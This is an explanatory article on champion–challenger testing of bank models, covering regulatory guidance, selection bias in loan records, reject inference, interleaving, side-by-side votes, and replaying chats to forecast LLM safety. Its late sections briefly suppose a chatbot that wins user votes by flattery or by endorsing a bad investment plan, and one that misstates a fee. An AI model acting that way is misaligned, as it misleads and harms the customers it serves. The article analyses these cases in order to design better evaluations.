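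This resembles a superiority rule, but without a sample size or a confidence level. A bank could also follow it without a champion–challenger test by comparing the forecasts in a shadow run, with the champion making every decision, although it would then have outcomes only for the customers the champion accepted. The regulators also recommended benchmarking, a wider comparison of a model's inputs and outputs with other models or data, but warned against taking too much comfort when a model and its benchmark agreed. For models that forecast far ahead, they wanted banks to add early-warning measures that start soon after the model's introduction, which is sensible for a lender facing a twelve-month wait. They also wanted the people who validate a model to have no stake in the result. In a champion–challenger test, the challenger's developers would therefore not decide alone whether it had won.

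On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced this text with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they issued with the FDIC. The new guidance describes outcomes analysis only in general terms, as a comparison of a model's outputs with real outcomes, and briefly mentions benchmarking as one way to assess a model's design. The law firm Orrick compared the two texts in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) and found that the new one drops the early-warning measures and the detailed discussion of parallel outcomes analysis.

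The new guidance is not enforceable. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance keeps some of the older advice, including that a model should generally be validated before its first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A challenger that decides 5% of real cases is already in use, so this advice seems to apply before the test begins.

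SR 26-2 covers the bank's scorecard and fraud model but not a chatbot, because the agencies left out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. They called both "novel and rapidly evolving". *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC's notice of the change, said the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

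The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin dated 4 November, announced a framework for bank examiners. Its title is the federal government's new name for AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can move money might be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Steptoe, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), notes that the framework creates no new requirements. It also highlights the OCC's view that validating a model once may not be enough if updates, new prompts or a supplier's changes can alter its behaviour. On that view, when a supplier updates the model behind a bank's chatbot, the updated model is a new challenger, even if nobody at the bank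 chose to test one.

British supervisors have kept the more specific advice. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024 for banks allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The authority expects these banks to do parallel outcomes analysis whenever they materially change a model. That includes models that adjust themselves, where many small changes may add up to a material one. A bank that retrains its fraud model every night therefore can't skip this analysis just because each night's change is small.

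The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects banks to compare a model's output with that of "challenger models" where practicable. It uses the term more broadly than lenders do, for any alternative version of a model, whether or not the bank might switch to it. It expects banks to have clear criteria for choosing between candidates but does not prescribe random allocation. A British bank could therefore do everything the authority describes without letting a challenger decide any real loans.

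### Who bears the challenger's mistakes

When a bank runs a live test, some of its customers are worse off than they would have been under the champion. If 4.6% of the challenger's borrowers default instead of 4.0%, that is 108 extra defaults among 18,000 borrowers. The bank can absorb the losses, but each of those borrowers may have trouble getting credit for years. Other applicants in the test may be refused loans they would have repaid, and the bank will probably never know who they were. None of these customers is likely to have been told about the test.

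When the challenger group is small, the customers who stay with the champion can lose too. If the challenger really is 0.4 points better, the slow 90/5/5 test leaves about 325,000 borrowers with the weaker model over three years, resulting in roughly 1,300 avoidable defaults. A bank that cared only about the average borrower and had no idea which model was better would have little reason to prefer a small group.

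The better reason to start small is that the challenger, unlike the champion, could still fail in a severe way nobody has seen. A reasonable compromise is to begin with a canary release, giving the challenger 1% of applicants for a month or two, and then move quickly to groups of equal size. If the shares change during the test, the bank should compare the models within each period and then combine the results. Otherwise, if the economy worsens as the challenger's share grows, the challenger will look worse than it is.

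The bank can also stop a test for harm on much weaker evidence than it needs to promote a challenger. A false alarm only delays an improvement, but waiting for statistical certainty exposes more people to the harm. Stopping early for harm doesn't make false promotions more likely, so the bank can check for harm every day without the corrections described above.

It is harder to decide how to treat customers who are already in difficulty. A collections challenger might recover more money by pressing people harder, and some of those people may be ill or out of work. Excluding these customers protects them during the test, but if the challenger wins and the bank then applies it to them, it will have no evidence of how it affects them. The bank could instead keep them on the champion's strategy after the promotion, or give the challenger to a few of them with a human reviewing each case.

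For yes/no decisions, the bank can greatly reduce the number of people exposed by using a shadow run to plan the test. Suppose each model approves 60% of applicants and they disagree on 10%. As in a shadow run, only the disagreements help show which model is better, so the bank can score everyone with both models and randomise only the disputed applicants. Suppose also that 8.8% of the borrowers approved only by the champion default, against 4.0% of those approved only by the challenger, which gives the same overall default rates of 4.0% and 3.6%. The bank then needs about 800 disputed applicants in each group, whereas in the full test, with 60,000 applicants in each group, the challenger would have decided differently from the champion for about 6,000 people. This design does not work if the challenger changes the price or credit limit for every customer, because the two models then treat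 few people alike.

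## Why can the champion's own records favour the wrong model?

If a bank scores the challenger on past loans to avoid a live test, which is slow and costs some customers money, it tests the challenger only on borrowers chosen using the champion's scores. The bank has thousands of these loans and knows how each one turned out. But it never lent to the applicants the champion ranked lowest, so it can't know which of them would have repaid. This causes selection bias, which in lending usually makes the challenger look better than it is.

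### How the cut-off distorts the comparison

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 200 of them would default. The champion and the challenger are equally good. Each flags half of the people who would default and a tenth of those who would repay, and their mistakes are independent. The bank refuses everyone the champion flags, 100 who would have defaulted and 80 who would have repaid. It lends to the other 820, of whom 100 default.

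The data scientists then run both models on the 820 loans. The challenger flags 50 of the 100 defaulters, along with 72 good customers. The champion flags nobody, because the bank has already turned away everyone it flagged. The challenger therefore appears to halve defaults. But if the bank switched to the challenger, the bank would again lend to 820 people, and 100 of them would default.

The records do support the narrower conclusion that defaults would fall to 50 if the bank kept the champion and also refused anyone the challenger flagged. That is a good reason to add the challenger as a second check, but not to replace the champion.

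Hand and Adams worked out the same effect for scorecards that produce a range of scores. They measured performance mainly with AUC, which is the same as the AUROC in the kidney study. For a scorecard, it is the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who defaulted. Their argument has four steps:

1. The bank lends only to applicants whose old score is above a cut-off, t.
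2. In the loan records, the old score therefore has no values below t. The applicants it marked as most likely to default are all missing.
3. The new score loses only part of its low range. Some applicants with low new scores had old scores above t, so they got loans and appear in the records. The less the two scores resemble each other, the more of these applicants there are.
4. Defaulters with very low scores are the easiest to tell from good borrowers. The old scorecard has lost all of its easy cases and the new one only some, so the old scorecard's AUC falls further, even if the two were equally good among all applicants.

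To estimate the size of the effect, Hand and Adams imagined two equally good scorecards. Each gives normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for people who would default and μ for people who would repay. If ρ is the correlation between the two scores within each group, the defaulters in the loan records have these distributions:

old score: φ(s) / Φ(−t) for s above t, and zero below it

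new score: φ(s) × Φ((ρs − t) / √(1 − ρ²)) / Φ(−t) for every s

Here φ is the normal curve and Φ(x) is the share of it below x. The extra factor in the second line is the chance that an applicant with new score s had an old score above t. This chance shrinks gradually as s falls, whereas the old scores are cut off sharply at t.

With a separation (μ) of 2.2, a correlation of 0.2 and a cut-off of 0.9, Hand and Adams reported that the new scorecard's AUC on the accepted loans was 0.209 higher than the old one's. Raising the correlation to 0.8 reduced the gap to 0.064, and lowering the cut-off to 0.1 instead reduced it to 0.073. The bias is therefore worst when the lender is strict (a high cut-off) and the new model works very differently from the old one (a low correlation).

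The direction of the effect is right, but 0.209 is probably too high. For a separation of 2.2, the 2011 slides give an AUC of 0.76 among all applicants, whereas the formulas above give 0.94 and a gap of only about 0.08. An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a separation of 1.0. At that separation, with the same correlation and cut-off, the AUC on the accepted loans falls to 0.64 for the old scorecard and 0.73 for the new one, a gap that would still persuade most lenders to switch. The abstract of Hand and Adams's 2014 journal version describes the same bias without giving figures.

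They also tested the idea on 42,000 personal loans from a large British bank. They used 20,000 to build an "old" scorecard with six variables and a "new" one with fifteen. From the other 22,000, they kept the 80% with the best old scores, as if the bank had refused the rest. On this selected sample the new scorecard had the higher AUC, 0.661 against 0.633. On all 22,000 loans its AUC was slightly lower, 0.676 against 0.681. The two were about equally good, but the selection alone shifted the comparison by 0.033 in favour of the new one. Even the full set presumably leaves out people the bank originally refused.

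FICO's *Truncation Bias in Score Validations* describes a lender that has refused every applicant with a FICO score below 680 and now uses its existing accounts to compare that score with a competitor's. According to FICO, both scores predict less well on these accounts than they would on all applicants, but the score used for screening loses more predictive power. FICO has an interest in this argument because it sells the score that many lenders already use, but Hand and Adams reached the same conclusion independently.

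Changing the performance measure does not remove the bias, which Hand and Adams also found with two other measures. Hand (2013), in *Assessing and evaluating scorecards*, separately objects that AUC effectively treats a lender as equally likely to accept 1% of applicants or 99%. He also tells lenders to decide whether they want to know how a scorecard performs on people they already thought worth accepting or on everyone who applies. A bank that is replacing its champion needs to know how the new scorecard performs on everyone who applies.

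### Blocked payments and untested patients

The same gap appears wherever a decision prevents people from learning the outcome, as when the bank's fraud model refuses a payment. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at eBay. The training data for February 2026 held 2.06 million approved transactions with known outcomes and 3.91 million that older models had blocked. The researchers had a language model write a rule for scoring the blocked transactions during training. The share of blocked money that was fraudulent was 6.8 percentage points higher with the resulting fraud model than with eBay's production score, averaged over three settings.

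Some of that gain may come from selection bias. Measuring the gain requires known outcomes, so the test presumably covered only transactions that the older models had let through, and the production score came from one of those models. The new model also beat an earlier version of the researchers' own model by 3.4 points. That comparison is more trustworthy because neither model had done the blocking.

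The bias can also favour the champion. In *Overcoming selectivity bias in evaluating new fraud detection systems*, Hand and Crowder (2012) consider credit cards, where a thief often makes several payments on one account. When the existing system detects a fraud, the bank closes the account, and the new system gets no chance to catch the thief's later payments. When only the new system detects it, the account stays open and the existing system gets more chances to catch the thief. Comparing the two detection rates directly therefore makes the existing system look better than it is. Which model old records favour depends on which cases are missing from them.

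Medical researchers have called this problem verification bias since at least the 1980s. Doctors send only some patients for the definitive test for a heart attack, so they never confirm whether the others had one. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that the choice depends on the patient's characteristics, the doctor's judgement and the hospital's resources, so the tested patients are not a random sample. Treatment can also hide outcomes. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient they expect never to wake, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. For such cases, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about what would have happened, and it scores the model in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain.

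### Accepting some would-be rejects

As a simple correction, FICO suggests applying an equally strict cut-off to the challenger's score and dropping the loans it would have refused. This treats the two scorecards equally, but it leaves only applicants whom both would accept (698 of the 1,000 in the example), so the bank learns nothing about the cases on which they disagree.

The most reliable solution is to lend to a small random sample of the people the bank would normally refuse. Few lenders do this, but Monedo, a company that made very small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses these loans to check the company's ordinary records. Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on repayments, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way.

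Random acceptance can be expensive. With the figures used earlier, a profit of $200 on a repaid loan and a loss of $3,000 on a default, a bank loses $440 per loan on average if 20% of the applicants it would normally have rejected default. Some of these borrowers also end up with a default on their record that the usual refusal would have prevented, though others get a loan they deserved and would not otherwise have received.

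If the bank only wants to choose between the two scorecards, it can cut the cost, as in the live test, by focusing on the applicants they disagree about. It already has outcomes for those the champion accepted, so it needs to lend only to a random sample of those that only the challenger would accept.

### Weighting the cases

Once the bank has randomly accepted some of these people, it needs to count each one as representing the others it refused. This is inverse-probability weighting. If yᵢ is 1 when borrower i defaults and 0 otherwise, and eᵢ is the chance that the bank would lend to that person, then

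estimated number of defaults = Σ yᵢ / eᵢ

where the sum covers everyone who got a loan. Someone who was certain to get one counts once, and someone with a 10% chance counts ten times.

The two scorecards from the end of the last section each approve 60% of applicants and disagree on 10%. Among 100,000 applicants, the champion accepts 5,000 whom the challenger rejects, and the bank's records show that 440 of them defaulted. The challenger accepts 5,000 whom the champion rejects. The bank lends to a random 500 of these, and 20 default. Since each had a 10% chance of a loan, the estimate is 20 / 0.1 = 200 defaults if all 5,000 had received loans, so switching would avoid about 240 defaults. Without the weights, the bank would compare 440 with 20 and expect to avoid 420.

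The estimate is rough because it depends on only 20 defaults. Allowing for chance, the true saving could be from about 145 to 335. The range is wider when acceptance is rarer, because each observed default then represents more unobserved ones.

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat imagines a company that blocks payments scoring above 50 but randomly lets 5% of them through. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50. The company lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 prove fraudulent. Each counts twenty times because only one in twenty was let through, so the estimate is 80,000 frauds above the cut-off. Another 10,000 frauds scored below it, so the model catches about 89% of all fraud. Counting the observed frauds without weights would give 4,000 out of 14,000, or 29%.

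Letting 4,000 frauds through to get this information is expensive. Manapat recommends letting through more of the payments that score just above the cut-off, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those with the highest scores. The company must record the probability of letting each payment through when it makes the decision, because the weight is calculated from it. A single fraud let through with a probability of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 frauds, which can change the whole estimate substantially.

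Many lenders have never accepted anyone at random, so they try to estimate each applicant's chance of acceptance from past decisions. This fails when the cut-off was strict, because no weighting of accepted applicants can represent a kind of applicant who never got a loan. It also fails if loan officers used information that the bank did not record. If an officer refused people who seemed evasive in an interview, applicants who look identical in the database may have very different chances of repaying. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in such cases the data may support only a range of answers. If a bank accepts 60% of applicants and 4% of those default, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 2.4% to 42.4%, depending on how many of the refused 40% would have defaulted. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates such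 ranges for the most severe losses and suggests paying to reveal the outcomes that narrow the range most per dollar.

### Inferring the missing outcomes

Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have behaved and adding those estimates to the data. It is much cheaper than lending to them. The estimates can come from other lenders' records, since a person refused by one bank may have borrowed from another. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia studied this practice with credit bureau records in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*. They found that leaving out refused applicants harmed forecasts of the default rate much more than it harmed the scorecard's ability to rank people, and that testing a scorecard only on accepted applicants could be misleading.

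More often, lenders use a model to fill in the refused applicants' outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues compared ways of doing this when training a new scorecard, and tested them on loans Monedo had approved at random. A scorecard trained without the refused applicants had an AUC of 0.798. Assuming that all of them would have defaulted reduced it to 0.668. The researchers' own method, which adds only the refused applicants whose outcomes it can predict with some confidence, raised it to 0.817. Only four of the nine corrections they tried, including their own, did better overall than leaving out the refused applicants.

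They had more success with evaluation, which means estimating how well a finished scorecard will perform on everyone who applies. Their method converts each refused applicant's old score to a probability of default and draws an outcome at random with that probability. It then calculates the scorecard's performance on accepted and refused applicants together, and averages the results over many draws. The table shows each method's typical error against the scorecard's real performance on the randomly approved loans.

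| Method | Error in AUC | Error in default rate among the best-scored 20–40% |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted loans only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| Accepted loans with estimated weights | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Estimated weights combined with predicted outcomes | Not available | 11.7 points |
| Randomly drawn outcomes for refused applicants | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

Estimated weights barely helped, and combining them with predicted outcomes, a method called doubly robust estimation, made the results much worse. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute this partly to the data, which had 2,409 variables, and partly to the changes needed to adapt the method to loans. For loans averaging $375, and assuming that the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes, they estimated that better training was worth about $3 per loan and that using better evaluation to decide how many people to accept was worth about $29.

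These results come from one lender with an unusually high default rate, and several of the researchers worked there. The results also concern how accurately the method predicts one scorecard's performance, not how well it chooses between a champion and a challenger. If the bank uses the champion's scores to fill in the missing outcomes, it will tend to record a default wherever the champion predicted one. The champion will then look accurate on the refused applicants whether or not it was, and the bank may have replaced a bias towards the challenger with one towards the champion. The bank could instead take the probabilities from a third model and check them against a few hundred loans made at random.

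## How does interleaving compare two models on the same user?

A champion–challenger test is slow partly because each person gets only one model's decision, and people usually differ from one another far more than two versions of a model do. When the output is a ranked list, such as the suspicious payments each fraud investigator works through, the bank can show the same person both models' choices.

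### The team draft

The best-known method, team-draft interleaving, works like two captains picking teams. Suppose the software gives an investigator four payments at a time. The champion ranks the waiting payments A, B, C, D, with the most suspicious first, and the challenger ranks them B, D, E, A.

1. The software flips a coin to decide which model goes first in this round. The champion does.
2. The software takes the champion's top payment, A, and then the challenger's top payment, B. It records which model supplied each one.
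3. It flips the coin again for the next round, and this time the challenger goes first. B is already on the list, so the software takes the challenger's next choice, D. The champion's first two choices are also on the list by now, so it supplies C.
4. The investigator sees the list A, B, D, C, with nothing to show where each payment came from, and marks B, D and C as worth pursuing.
5. The challenger supplied two of the marked payments and the champion one, so the challenger wins this list.

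If both models have the same top choice, the coin decides which gets the credit, so neither gains from it over many lists.

One list is weak evidence, so the bank repeats this many times and applies a sign test. Suppose that after 1,000 lists the challenger has won 330, the champion has won 270, and 400 are ties. The data scientists drop the ties and calculate the statistic as in McNemar's test, which gives (330 − 270)² / 600 = 6, above the usual cutoff of 3.84. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.5% of the time.

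The same draft works with more than two models. *Sensitive and Scalable Online Evaluation with Theoretical Guarantees* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2017) describes a version called multileaving, in which the software takes one item from each model in random order before starting another round. With ten challengers and a list of ten, each model supplies at most one item per list, so the bank needs more lists to tell any two models apart.

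### How an interleaving method can favour the wrong model

Team-draft interleaving was a response to a flaw in balanced interleaving, which Thorsten Joachims proposed in the early 2000s. Balanced interleaving merges the lists so that the top of the merged list always contains about as many of one model's top choices as the other's. It differs from team draft mainly in how it gives credit. If the user clicks one item, the model that ranked that item higher wins.

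This goes wrong when the two rankings are nearly the same, for example when the challenger's ranking is the champion's with the first item moved to the end.

| Item clicked | Champion's rank | Challenger's rank | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | Champion |
| B | 2 | 1 | Challenger |
| C | 3 | 2 | Challenger |
| D | 4 | 3 | Challenger |

If a user clicked one of the four items at random, the challenger would win three times out of four. Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues pointed out this bias in *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* (2012). In a team draft, each model supplies two of the four items, so random clicks favour neither model.

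*Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* (Bi, Castells and colleagues, 2022) keeps the balanced merge but corrects how clicks are credited to each model. It uses inverse-probability weighting, the method that lets a lender count one randomly accepted borrower as several refused ones. Here the weights correct for each model's chance of receiving a click at each position in the merged list.

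*Taking the Counterfactual Online* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) uses a three-item example to prove that the team draft has a flaw of its own. Suppose the champion ranks three payments A, B, C and the challenger ranks them B, C, A. Investigators always read the first payment on a list, read the second 60% of the time and read the third 30% of the time. When they read a payment, they mark A 10% of the time, C 90% of the time and B never. These percentages are invented, but the rest of the example follows from the algorithm.

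Shown on its own, the challenger's list would get 0.57 marks on average and the champion's 0.37, because the challenger ranks the valuable payment, C, second. But in every merged list, A and B fill the first two places and C comes third. Each model supplies C half the time, so the credit for C cancels out. The champion always supplies A, so it gets all the credit for A. The champion wins about 19% of the lists and the challenger about 12%, and more data would make the bank more confident in the wrong conclusion.

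How much this matters in practice is unclear. Airbnb's engineers say they have seen no problems from it, and they argue that moving an item by one place is too small a change to count as an improvement (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*). Their evidence is that a related measure correlated slightly better with A/B tests when it ignored shifts of up to two places (0.66) instead of one (0.64). That difference is very small for a sample of about 30 experiments. Their argument is also weaker for short lists, where moving an item by one place can halve the chance that anyone reads it.

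### Why interleaving needs less traffic

Each user in an interleaving test serves as their own control, so differences between people, such as how strict an investigator is, largely cancel out.

Interleaving also gets information from people who don't help distinguish the models in an A/B test. Suppose 2% of visitors to a holiday-rental site make a booking, and a new ranking model would raise this to 2.02%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for loans, an A/B test needs about 7.7 million visitors in each group to detect the gain. Most of the people who book would have booked something under either model, and an A/B test counts them the same way in both groups. With an interleaved list, their bookings also show which model's suggestion they chose.

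Suppose half of the bookings can each be credited to only one model, and the better model gets credit for 52.5% of those. The site then needs about 3,100 such bookings, which would take roughly 310,000 visitors, about a fiftieth of the 15.4 million in the A/B test. The saving depends heavily on the assumed 52.5%. At 51%, the site would need about 2 million visitors, an eighth of the A/B test's total.

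Iizuka, Morita and Kato (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons*, identified another source of the advantage, which depends on when users leave the list. In their model, users click an item only if they look at it and find it relevant. Let r₁ be the average relevance of the better model's items and r₂ that of the weaker model's. The chance that a user looks at an item is f(r), where r is the relevance of the best items on offer, and f falls as r rises because satisfied users leave. Expected clicks per item are then:

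| | Better model's items | Weaker model's items |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | f(r₁) × r₁ | f(r₂) × r₂ |
| Interleaving | f(r₁) × r₁ | f(r₁) × r₂ |

In an A/B test, users who see only the weaker model's list keep looking until they find something acceptable, which hides some of its weakness. When interleaving merges both models' lists, the better model's items satisfy users first, and they leave before clicking on the weaker model's items.

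Iizuka and colleagues tried the function f(r) = 1 / (αr + 1), where a larger α means that users leave more readily. If r₁ is 0.8, r₂ is 0.4 and α is 1, an A/B test would record 0.44 and 0.29 clicks, and interleaving would record 0.44 and 0.22. If α is 100, the A/B test would record 0.0099 and 0.0098, which are nearly impossible to tell apart, while interleaving would still show a ratio of two to one.

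If whether a user looks at an item doesn't depend on relevance, f is constant, the two rows of the table are the same, and interleaving loses this advantage. Iizuka and colleagues tested this with simulated users on nine standard search datasets, showing five results at a time. When the simulated users tended to leave after finding a relevant result, interleaving picked the wrong ranking less often than an A/B test. When they read everything and clicked on every relevant result, there was little or no difference between the two methods.

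The bank's investigators may be more like the second kind of user, since their job is to review every payment on the list. Interleaving could still help them, because the model assumes all users are alike and so leaves out the benefit of each person serving as their own control. It also assumes the two rankings share no items, but an updated model usually ranks many of the same items as the old one.

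### How often interleaving agrees with an A/B test

Early studies mainly tested whether interleaving could detect differences that other measures missed. In 2008 the inventors of the team draft tested it and the balanced method on a search engine for scientific papers, and found both much more accurate and sensitive than simple counts of how people used the results. Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, compared interleaving with the traditional approach, in which assessors judge the results for a fixed set of queries. Chapelle and colleagues then combined data from two large commercial search engines and a search system for scientific literature.

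As Zhang and colleagues note, this early work at the search companies did not examine whether interleaving reached the same conclusions as A/B tests. Bi and colleagues at Amazon made that comparison in ten product search experiments. They reported that interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as A/B testing and that its results correlated highly with the A/B measurements. Another Amazon paper, *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems*, reports 75 large experiments and recommends relying less on offline tests and going straight to interleaving. That would save time, but it would also expose customers to less-tested models, and every user in an interleaving test sees some of the challenger's choices.

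Airbnb has more reason than most companies to want faster tests. Its customers travel only about twice a year and may search for days before booking, so an A/B test takes weeks. An offline test on past searches takes an hour or two, but it has the same selection problem that lenders have, because the records show only how people responded to listings the old model displayed.

Zhang and colleagues therefore added interleaving as a middle stage, and changed the team draft in two ways. They flipped the coin only once per search, and they gave no credit when both models would supply the same listing next. The remaining listings were paired, one from each model, and if the user later booked one of a pair, the model that supplied it got the credit. The researchers then counted how many users favoured each model overall. Since people often see a listing several times before booking it, the booking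 counted in every search where the listing appeared during the experiment.

The engineers also built in a check that the software shows both models equally often and puts each first equally often. If it does not, they discard the experiment. In one example the differences were no more than 0.02%.

Across 29 ranking models tested with both interleaving and A/B tests, the two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, and the sizes of the measured effects had a correlation of 0.6. Interleaving needed about a fiftieth of the traffic. In one test, the rankings were deliberately made worse by moving a random listing to the top. The A/B test took weeks to reach a conclusion, whereas interleaving detected the loss of bookings from one day's data on a fraction of the traffic.

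With only 29 models, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 65% to 92%. Some disagreements may be errors in the A/B tests, which are noisy too. The researchers included only models that had changed little or not at all between the two tests, which makes the comparison fairer. But Airbnb uses interleaving to choose which models go on to an A/B test, so models that did badly are probably under-represented. The figures are therefore better evidence of how often an interleaving winner goes on to do well than of how often interleaving rejects a good model. They support using interleaving to choose candidates for an A/B test, as Airbnb does, but not using it to replace the A/B test.

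### Where interleaving breaks down

In one of the cases where Airbnb's interleaving and A/B test results differed, the cause was clear. The challenger ranked listings by how likely the user was to book them, then moved some to serve a second goal, which the engineers hoped to improve without losing bookings. Bookings stayed about the same in the A/B test, but the challenger lost heavily in interleaving. Users who saw only its list were content to book from it, but when its listings appeared beside the champion's, users found the champion's more attractive and chose those.

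Interleaving has a similar problem with any model that chooses a list as a whole. Suppose the bank's challenger builds each list so that the payments come from different suspected gangs. Once the software merges this list with the champion's, half of the challenger's selection is missing and several payments may come from the same gang. The result is weak evidence of how investigators would do with the challenger's full list. Airbnb had a further difficulty because it draws a map from the list of results, so changing the list could disrupt the rest of the page.

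Zhang and colleagues' alternative, counterfactual evaluation, combines an A/B test with a shadow run. Both models rank the listings for every search, but each user sees only one model's list. If the user books a listing, the researchers check where the other model would have put it. The booking counts in favour of the displayed model if that model ranked the listing much higher than the other did, but a difference of one or two places doesn't count. Depending on the measure, the method was 15 to 100 times as fast as a normal A/B test, and in 30 experiments the main measure had a correlation of 0.65 with the A/B results.

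This method keeps each list whole, but it has its own bias. Both models can use the user's most recent clicks, including clicks on the other model's suggestions, so a model that is much better at using them gains an unfair advantage.

Interleaving also takes more compute per request than an A/B test, because both models must process every request. Unlike in a shadow run, the user has to wait for the slower model, since the software can't merge the lists until it has both. Airbnb keeps the delay acceptable by calling the two models at the same time, and the total extra compute is modest because only a small share of its traffic is in these tests. Interleaving is also awkward when the outcome is an amount, such as revenue, instead of a choice.

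### Side-by-side votes on language-model answers

The bank also has a chatbot that answers customers' questions. Software can't interleave answers from two versions of the chatbot, because alternating their sentences would produce an answer that neither version gave. Software could merge the documents that the two versions look up before answering, but customers see the answer, and few would click on the documents.

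The closest equivalent is side-by-side voting. The software sends the same question to both models and shows the answers next to each other in random order, without the models' names. The user votes for one or declares a tie. The bank can then apply the same sign test as before. Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, uses this design to compare models from many companies.

With many models, few pairs meet often enough for a separate sign test, so statisticians usually fit one rating R to each model. On the scale used in chess, the chance that model 1 beats model 2 is

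P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 20 points means winning about 53%. Detecting a 20-point lead takes about 2,400 votes, not counting ties. If one customer in twenty voted, the bank would have to generate two answers to nearly 50,000 questions.

Voting gives each question to both models, as interleaving does, but the user knows that the models are being compared. With interleaving, investigators reveal their preferences by doing their normal work, whereas voters have to read and judge two answers. Customers who make that effort may not be typical. The bank could reduce this bias by asking a random sample of customers to vote, but it could not make them answer.

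The comparison also becomes less clean after the first question in a conversation. If the chatbot continues from the answer the user preferred, both models have that answer in their history, and the losing model must build on text it would not have written. Comparing only the first answers avoids this problem but misses failures that appear only in long conversations.

Side-by-side votes can also penalise caution, for the same reason that Airbnb's challenger lost. Suppose a customer asks whether to move her savings into a single company's shares. One answer explains the risk and suggests that she speak to an adviser, and the other names a company. She might be satisfied with the careful answer if she saw it alone, but next to a direct answer it can look evasive and lose the vote.

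### Harms that cost the challenger nothing

Interleaving and voting both record only what a person chose. A harm lowers the challenger's score only if it changes that choice.

Users' votes don't reflect harms they don't notice. Suppose the bank's new chatbot tells customers that an overdraft is free when it costs $15, and the old one gives the correct fee. Customers who don't know the fee can't tell which answer is right, and some will prefer to be told it's free. Programmers have the same difficulty when two models write working code but one leaves a security hole. They see that both programs run, and may choose the shorter one.

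Harmful behavior that users like, such as flattery, raises a model's interleaving score. A/B tests can reward it too. For example, a chatbot may win votes by agreeing with a customer's bad investment plan.

The harm can also fall on people who never see the investigators' list and so have no say in the comparison, such as innocent customers whose accounts the bank freezes. Suppose the challenger won 20 of its 330 lists by a single payment that the investigator marked as worth pursuing but that led to a wrongful freeze. Without credit for those payments, the 20 wins would become ties and the score would be 310 to 270. The test statistic would fall from 6 to 2.8, below the cutoff, so the bank could no longer rule out luck.

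The bank can catch this kind of error by giving credit only once it knows whether a payment was fraudulent, much as Airbnb counts bookings instead of clicks. It then has to wait weeks for customers to report thefts, which loses some of interleaving's speed. Withholding credit also doesn't penalise the challenger for freezing an innocent customer's account, so the bank needs a separate measure of wrongful freezes, such as a guardrail in its promotion rule.

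Even a harm that the user notices barely lowers the challenger's score. A sign test counts a list that wins by two marks to none the same as one that wins by two to one, and a chatbot answer that could cost a customer her savings loses one vote, just as an answer with a spelling mistake would.

The bank can look for some of these harms in the test's records, which include both models' outputs for every request. Reviewers who know the correct fees and can find out which customers were innocent could check a random sample. The sample should include many of the challenger's wins, because harms that users like will tend to be among them.

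## Can replayed conversations predict how a new language model will behave?

Side-by-side voting shows customers the answers of the bank's new chatbot before anyone knows how often they are harmful. The bank could first test the chatbot on recorded chats, as it would test a new fraud model on recorded payments. But a recorded chat stops being useful after the new chatbot's first reply, because the customer's later messages respond to the old chatbot.

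Suppose a customer writes, "Why did you charge me $15?" The old chatbot asks which account she means, and she answers, "The student one." The new chatbot would have looked up the charge and explained it immediately. In a replay, it still receives her answer to a question it never asked, so its second reply doesn't show how it would behave with a real customer.

The problem is worse for AI agents, because they use tools such as databases or payment software and their actions have effects outside the conversation. If the old chatbot has already frozen a customer's card, the new one's request to freeze it returns an error that would not occur in normal use. The dummy tools that engineers use in a shadow run only record such requests, but an agent needs a believable response before it can take its next step. A single coding task can involve hundreds of such steps.

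OpenAI avoids part of this problem by replaying one reply at a time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and reports tests of it on four of the company's GPT-5 models.

### How deployment simulation works

1. **Sample.** The researchers take recent conversations with the model now in use and pick users' messages at random. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discard the rest.
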